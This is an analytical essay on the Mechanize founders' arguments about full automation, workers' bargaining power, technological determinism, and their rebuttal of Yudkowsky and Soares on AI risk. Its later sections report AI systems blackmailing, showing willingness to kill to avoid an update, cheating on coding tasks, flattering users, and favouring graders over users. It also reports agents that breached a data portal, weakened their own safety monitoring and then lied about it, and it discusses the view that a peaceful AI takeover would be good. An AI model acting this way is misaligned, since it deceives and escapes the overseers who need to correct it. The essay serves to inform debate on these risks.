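Norway is a more hopeful case, and probably the best support for the founders' argument, since they reassure only citizens of high-income democracies. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a study in which countries that were already fairly democratic avoided the political damage that oil did elsewhere. But oil supplies only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, so the government still depends on people who work.

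Last, the founders argue that the rich have less political power than people think. They write that campaign spending has only small effects on voters, and that the rich would have abolished progressive taxes long ago if they could. This is a fair point about the present, but the rich failed to abolish those taxes in countries that needed workers, and the workers' power may be what stopped them. Kulveit and colleagues add that governments have always needed human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders.

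Trammell and Patel are more optimistic about democracy. They argue that redistribution should become easier once governments no longer need to reward hard work. They also think ordinary people could keep some power through their ability to cause damage, which AI may increase. But it would be alarming if people's incomes depended on the threat of damage.

In his earlier article on wages, Barnett warned that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and would then be unable to live on their wages. *Life after work* omits this warning. In a stable democracy, the danger may be small in any one year, but people would depend on its politics indefinitely.

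### People with little capital, and people in poor countries

The founders expect even a small amount of capital to pay for a comfortable retirement. Suppose a family has $20,000 in an index fund that grows tenfold with the economy. They would then have $200,000, which pays $10,000 a year at a 5% return. That isn't enough for a comfortable retirement, though the $60,000 a year from a 30% return might be. So the founders' expectation depends on very high returns and on owning the right kind of asset.

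Many families own no such assets. Trammell and Patel report that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42% held no stocks in 2022. Among the poorer half of Americans, about half of all wealth is real estate, and a cheap house is of little use to an automated economy. The fastest-growing companies may also stay private, open only to large investors. Without a global tax on capital, Trammell and Patel expect almost everything to end up belonging to whoever was richest at the start, or their heirs. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) found their argument hard to follow because it combines many separate questions, such as how easily machines replace workers and who ends up paying a tax.

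Poor countries have a worse problem. For decades they have grown by importing machines and know-how that made their cheap labor more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop working once labor is no longer scarce. Natural resources wouldn't make up for the loss, because they earn only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own many of those in poor countries.

*Life after work* says little about people outside high-income democracies. The founders say full automation will probably make "most people vastly better off", but most people don't live in those countries, and welfare states spend nearly all their money at home. People in poor countries might still gain a lot from cheaper goods and better medicine, but they would need some way to pay for them.

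### Would people still pay for human work?

Some customers will want a human musician or athlete even if a robot performs just as well. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows how this preference could lead to workers receiving most of the economy's income. He imagines a person who can get up to 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods but at most 1 from human services. Once machine-made goods are plentiful, another one adds almost nothing, so the person spends nearly all additional money on human services.

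Trammell doubts that this will happen. People would also compete for other scarce things, such as beachfront land, and might never tire of buying extra years of life. Their time is limited too, so someone who prefers a robotaxi won't take even a free ride with a human driver, and a human concert would have to compete with much better entertainment than we have now.

Even so, pay doesn't have to fall when workers' share of income shrinks. Trammell notes that in the simplest models, wages rise after full automation because people gain from trading with machines. Wages fall in Barnett's analysis because he assumes that land or capital becomes scarce. Both think either outcome is possible. In Trammell's case, workers could be better off than today and still have very little economic power.

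### What the evidence from 2026 can tell us

*Life after work* promises trillions of digital workers and robots. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimated in October 2026 that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once, or billions using efficient open models. One trillion frontier agents would be nearly 6,000 times the top of that range. Epoch also found that the price of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued, the same money would buy 6,000 times as many agents in under four years. But the benchmarks behind the price estimate cover math, science and games of skill, and agents can't yet replace most workers.

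Robots are further behind. Erdil and Besiroglu left the cost of robots out of the growth model, citing only a 2015 figure of about $100,000 for a spot-welding robot. They put the value of all US capital at $70 trillion, which would buy about two such robots per American. For each American to have thousands, robots would have to become far cheaper or build most of the other robots.

Forecasts of jobs and output for the next few years describe a much milder change than an economy ten times as large in which nobody needs to work. The extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* would still be a huge shock, with GDP 32% higher by 2030 and wages in cognitive jobs 11.5% lower than they would be without AI. Wages in other jobs would grow faster than without AI.

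Current job and productivity figures can't be used to test the founders' claim either. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil put the full automation of remote work about 20 years away, and physical work would presumably take longer. Wage growth before then may also be misleading. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek describes how automation could raise wages up to some threshold and then make them collapse. Workers who did well in the 2030s would have little reason to demand a share of the capital while they still had the bargaining power to get it.

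## Can AI be steered or stopped, and is it dangerous enough to try?

Workers who expect to lose their bargaining power might want to delay full automation, or to steer AI toward tools that help people instead of replacing them. Mechanize's founders argued against both ideas. They wrote in October 2025 that nobody can prevent full automation, and in November that there is no real evidence for the best-known argument for trying to prevent it, which is that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

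### Why the founders think full automation is inevitable

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor despite any barriers people build. This is a strong form of technological determinism, the view that physics and incentives, more than choice, settle which technologies appear and in what order.

Their first evidence is that inventors often come up with the same thing at the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminum in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The founders also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained it.

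Isolated societies also develop similar technologies and institutions. When the Spanish reached the Aztecs in 1519, the two civilizations had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farms, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. It is weaker evidence about what whole societies can choose, because rival inventors usually worked in places that wanted the product and let them sell it. It also suggests that Mechanize is replaceable. If another company would soon have done the same work, the founders can't claim much credit for the benefits of automation or be blamed for much of the harm.

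The founders think a society can give up a technology only if it has a good substitute or if the technology pays off slowly. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal, gas and hydroelectricity. Nothing could replace nuclear weapons, so several countries built them. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery failed in the 19th century, and so did American limits on strong encryption in the 1990s. The founders don't count human cloning as an exception, because it would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage and only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

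Nuclear weapons support the claim that the world won't forgo a decisive technology, but they are a poor example of one that nobody can control. Only nine countries have them, and the world's stockpile has fallen by more than 80% since the mid-1980s. Mechanize's founders concede that delay and regulation may be possible. A delay as long as the one for cloning would be a huge success for people who want more time to make AI safe.

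The last step of the argument is that AI agents should outcompete workers who use AI tools. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, while a company that builds a thousand robot cleaners can clean a thousand rooms at once without any workers. The founders think the same is true of virtually every job.

### Wheels, solar panels and AI itself

Luke Drago, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, answered the essay point by point. The title of his reply, *Technocalvinism*, refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved.

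The founders list the wheel among the things that distant civilizations invented independently. But the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys and never used them for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draft animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows or pulled carts themselves, and that the Incas had llamas. He adds that the recipe for Roman concrete was lost for well over a thousand years.

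These cases count against the claim that societies develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. They are weaker evidence against the claim that societies all end up in the same place, since Mexico now uses wheels. Drago answers that those wheels came from elsewhere. If no society had taken up the wheel, nobody would have known it was missing.

Drago's best example of steering is renewable energy. Governments subsidized solar power for decades while it was too expensive to compete, and manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they made more of them. Solar now competes with fossil fuels on price. Drago calls this differential technological development, deliberately speeding up some technologies relative to others. He thinks AI's history is another example of steering. Google published the research behind modern language models when it could have kept it secret,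 and OpenAI began as a nonprofit with donors who expected no return.

The founders could reply that solar power succeeded because it does the same job as coal. So the dispute depends on whether augmentation can do the same job as automation. Drago gives reasons to think it can, at least for a while. Augmentation has more potential customers, so its makers can learn faster, and narrow tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can be superhuman without replacing anyone. He also suggests giving each person an AI that knows their values and works on their behalf, which is what his company, Workshop Labs, is building. He admits he can't guarantee any of this will work.

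The founders have the better argument about the long run on this point. If a machine eventually does every part of a job better and more cheaply, keeping a person involved only adds cost. Drago's personal AIs don't really avoid this, because they would do much of the work themselves. They might change who owns the machines and collects the income, and the founders' argument about robot cleaners doesn't settle that question.

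### Does it matter how we get there?

*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the founders, accepts a good deal of technological determinism but rejects their conclusion. It argues that an outcome can be delayed for a very long time even when things tend toward it, just as water tends to run downhill but some stays in mountain lakes and glaciers. It also argues that how an inevitable outcome comes about matters. The United States, Canada, Australia and India were all going to leave British rule eventually, but Canada and Australia left gradually and peacefully, while India's independence came with mass displacement and hundreds of thousands of deaths.

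The same writer grants that delay does harm, since self-driving cars and other technologies could save many lives. But faster progress leaves less time to pass laws and prepare for engineered plagues or cyberattacks. The founders would have to show that the lives saved are worth the added risk, but their essay has only a few sentences on the benefits and none on the risks.

It ends with a job advertisement that invites engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago finds this absurd because people who truly believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to recruit for it. He compares them to Marx, who called the workers' revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet urging workers to start it. Drago suspects the claim of inevitability is itself a recruiting tool, in a field where a few talented people make a large difference.

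The founders can consistently call full automation inevitable and try to hasten it, because an event that is certain to happen can still happen sooner or later. But if engineers can bring it forward, other people can delay it, and both are responsible for the timing. Its inevitability is no reason to hurry. The case for hurrying depends on whether the benefits outweigh the dangers, so the second essay matters more than the first.

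### The book the founders chose to answer

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The founders take the book's two main claims to be that current training methods will give AI systems preferences very different from ours, and that once such systems become more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

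The founders chose the book because they found no standard text for the AI safety community, and it was the closest thing to one. One commenter on Barnett and colleagues' Effective Altruism Forum essay objected that critics can read several texts and answer the best version of an argument. Others in the field agree that AI might take over but don't accept the book's case. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* calls a takeover plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's near-certainty. So even a complete refutation of the book would leave much of the worry about AI unanswered.

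*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a partly sympathetic response, says Barnett and Erdil find it suspicious that safety researchers reach the same conclusion by so many different arguments. It points out that people also predicted human-level AI for different reasons, and that some of them predicted well despite being wrong about the method.

### Is AI misbehavior alien or human?

Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of AI misbehavior in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, an online supplement to their book. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed and attempted blackmail. In a scenario that Anthropic built, nine of ten models showed willingness to kill a person to avoid an update. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks, xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT began flattering users after an update, and several chatbots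 reinforced their users' delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares see these cases as signs of the "alien drives" that their theory predicts.

Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all of these things too, and point out that Hitler was human. They add that AIs rarely behave this way in ordinary use, and that if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to think, AIs with similar morals should be too.

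The founders are probably right that these six cases are poor evidence of alien minds, since models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of blackmail and flattery. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, by a writer who does worry about AI risk, makes the related point that a model has to grasp human concepts such as honesty very early in its training.

But the same supplement has stranger examples that the founders don't discuss. Conversations between models can drift into gibberish, and a Claude model playing Minecraft kept walling other players into a small box to protect them. S.K. gives another example in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, which is GPT-4o's unexplained fascination with spirals.

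The dispute over "alien" may matter less than either side thinks. One commenter on the forum called it a red herring, because a single superintelligent human with selfish goals would also be dangerous. The six cases do show that developers got behavior they hadn't intended. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point well with the delusions. ChatGPT will explain, when asked in the abstract, that encouraging a psychotic person's delusions is harmful, but in a long conversation it may do so anyway.

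### Is training more like evolution or like upbringing?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favored people who had children, but it gave them a taste for sweet food and an interest in sex, and they later invented ice cream and birth control. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to produce similar surprises.

Barnett and colleagues think training an AI is more like raising a child than like natural selection. A child raised where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very likely grow up to think so too. They reason that natural selection can change only genes, which contain none of what a person learns in life, while gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, adjusts all the numbers, called parameters, that determine the network's behavior.

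In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another of the book's supplements, Yudkowsky and Soares accept the technical difference but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that the human genome, at about 750 megabytes, is too small to encode a complete guide to seeming friendly, and that making people who really care about their friends was simpler. But a network with billions of parameters can store a vast number of separate conversational patterns, so it can learn to sound friendly in almost any situation without caring about anyone.

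A forum commenter raised a different problem. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter, but developers don't choose the individual adjustments. They choose data and a scoring rule, and the procedure calculates the adjustments from those.

The founders weaken the analogy with evolution, but their own analogy with a child's moral learning has a gap. Children pick up moral views with the help of social instincts that evolution supplied, such as wanting approval and disliking being shamed, and nobody knows whether training gives a network anything equivalent. Fine control over a model's behavior in training is useful, but two models that behave identically in training can behave differently later.

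### One try, or many?

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between the time before an AI could kill everyone and the time after. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas "need to work after the gap, on the first try".

The founders don't expect such a sharp division. They expect AI systems to pass through a middle ground like Microsoft's, which is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but can't conquer the world. At that stage, developers can see problems and fix them. Their example is OpenAI's models, which became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company kept releasing them and fixing what went wrong.

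Gradual progress doesn't fully answer the book's argument. A thread on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, in which you are thinking of making a man called Bob dictator of your country. You could first make him pretend dictator of a town, but he'd know the townspeople could still throw him out, so his good behavior would tell you little about what he'd do with an army.

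An alignment researcher in the thread replied that there would be many Bobs, each with a bigger job than the last. He thought it would be odd if all of them hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He expected plenty of warnings, and thought that if things went badly, people would have "had many shots and missed them all". Another participant feared that outcome, because developers who keep training until a test finds no problems may only have taught the model to pass the test.

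This seems to be the real crux. Iteration works if failures show up early and if fixing the visible ones also fixes their causes.

### What happened in 2026

Research and incidents from 2026 give some evidence on both conditions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one RL run that had no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers favored another. Later versions more often chose the behavior the grader favored.

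The study supports the founders in one way, because it turns a worry about hidden motives into something researchers can measure. But the models had learned to prioritize the score over the people it was supposed to serve. The founders write that "you do get what you train for", which is not reassuring if training produces models motivated to please graders. Graders are also part of what Mechanize sells, though the study didn't test its products.

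Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported more encouraging results in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. But training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores without improving the results of separate audits. This direct training is close to the observe-and-patch method that the founders credit for the progress since GPT-1. So some alignment training does carry over to new situations, but patching visible failures may not.

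Yudkowsky and Soares had already responded to good results of this sort in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* They describe a language model as machinery that switches between personas, and say the important question is what drives the machinery that picks the persona. Kutasov and colleagues' experiments can't answer that question. But this objection applies equally to every good result, so researchers have no way to make progress against it.

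The incidents are harder to interpret. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal. *Information Age*'s *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government didn't hear about the breach until September and that the prime minister called its direct effects minor. In two other cases, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

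So far the world looks much like the one the founders described, where failures are visible and survivable and companies respond to them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes an 11-day pause in training its most capable models after one gained limited internet access, followed by tighter containment. But fixing failures as they appear depends on developers seeing what their systems do, so agents that weaken monitoring and lie about it are a problem for this approach, whatever their reasons.

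### Who has the unfalsifiable theory?

The founders' most general complaint is that no observation could count against the book. Yudkowsky and Soares treat misbehavior as confirmation of their theory, and friendly behavior as only weak evidence against it because companies train for it. Barnett and colleagues say this reasoning would let you suspect anyone. Their example is a coworker who brings cookies to the office. The coworker might be planning to poison everyone, but you'd be foolish to believe that without some specific sign of it.

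The comparison with a coworker isn't quite fair. We trust the coworker because we know how rarely people poison each other. We have no such record for superintelligent AI, and nobody repeatedly trained the coworker to look harmless. Still, the founders are right that a theory deserves less confidence if it explains every result only afterward. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* agrees, but allows that the pessimists may still be right. A claim about the first superintelligence can be true even if nobody can test it safely beforehand.

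The optimists have the same problem. If they also expect models to be mostly well-behaved until superintelligence arrives, then good behavior today isn't evidence for one theory over the other.

Drago also argues that Mechanize's claim can't be tested. The founders say people can't hold back a technology that offers a quick, decisive advantage. When people do hold a technology back, as with cloning, the founders conclude that its advantage must have been slow or small. To make the claim testable, they would have to say in advance which technologies are decisive and how long a delay would prove them wrong.

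### Would it be bad if AIs took over peacefully?

Barnett disagrees with many of his critics about what would count as a disaster, as well as how likely one is. In 2023 he wrote, "A peaceful AI takeover would be good, IMO." He meant that AIs would gain legal rights and people would hire them to run society. When critics of the October essay raised the subject in 2025, he said that violent takeover would be wrong, but that people willingly handing power to AIs would probably be "morally good, or at least morally neutral". He also said it would be bad if AIs left large numbers of people destitute.

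Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, had started that exchange with a harsh post about the essay. He thought the founders ignored the possibility that humanity will get better at coordinating, and he called their moral case sanitized public relations. As he understood it, at least one founder holds that AIs matter morally because they have goals, whether or not they are conscious. Someone with that view might not much mind if AIs replaced people. Kulveit also quoted an earlier comment in which Barnett described a gradual loss of human control, possibly ending in extinction, as "somewhat likely" and "very bad". Barnett answered that he had worded the comment poorly and that he had never objected to peaceful transfers of power the way he objected to violent ones.

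Kulveit's suggestion that the founders were rationalizing their business is hard to prove, and another participant pointed out that they had held similar views well before they started the company. The disagreement about values matters more. A reader who thinks humanity would lose something by handing over control, even voluntarily, could accept the founders' forecasts and still want to slow AI down. The October essay promises longer lives and less suffering but doesn't mention that one of its authors would welcome such a handover.

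Barnett also said pausing AI development wouldn't meaningfully reduce the chance of a violent takeover. Kutasov and colleagues' work is some evidence against this. They found better training methods by experimenting on older models, so at least some useful safety research could continue during a pause.
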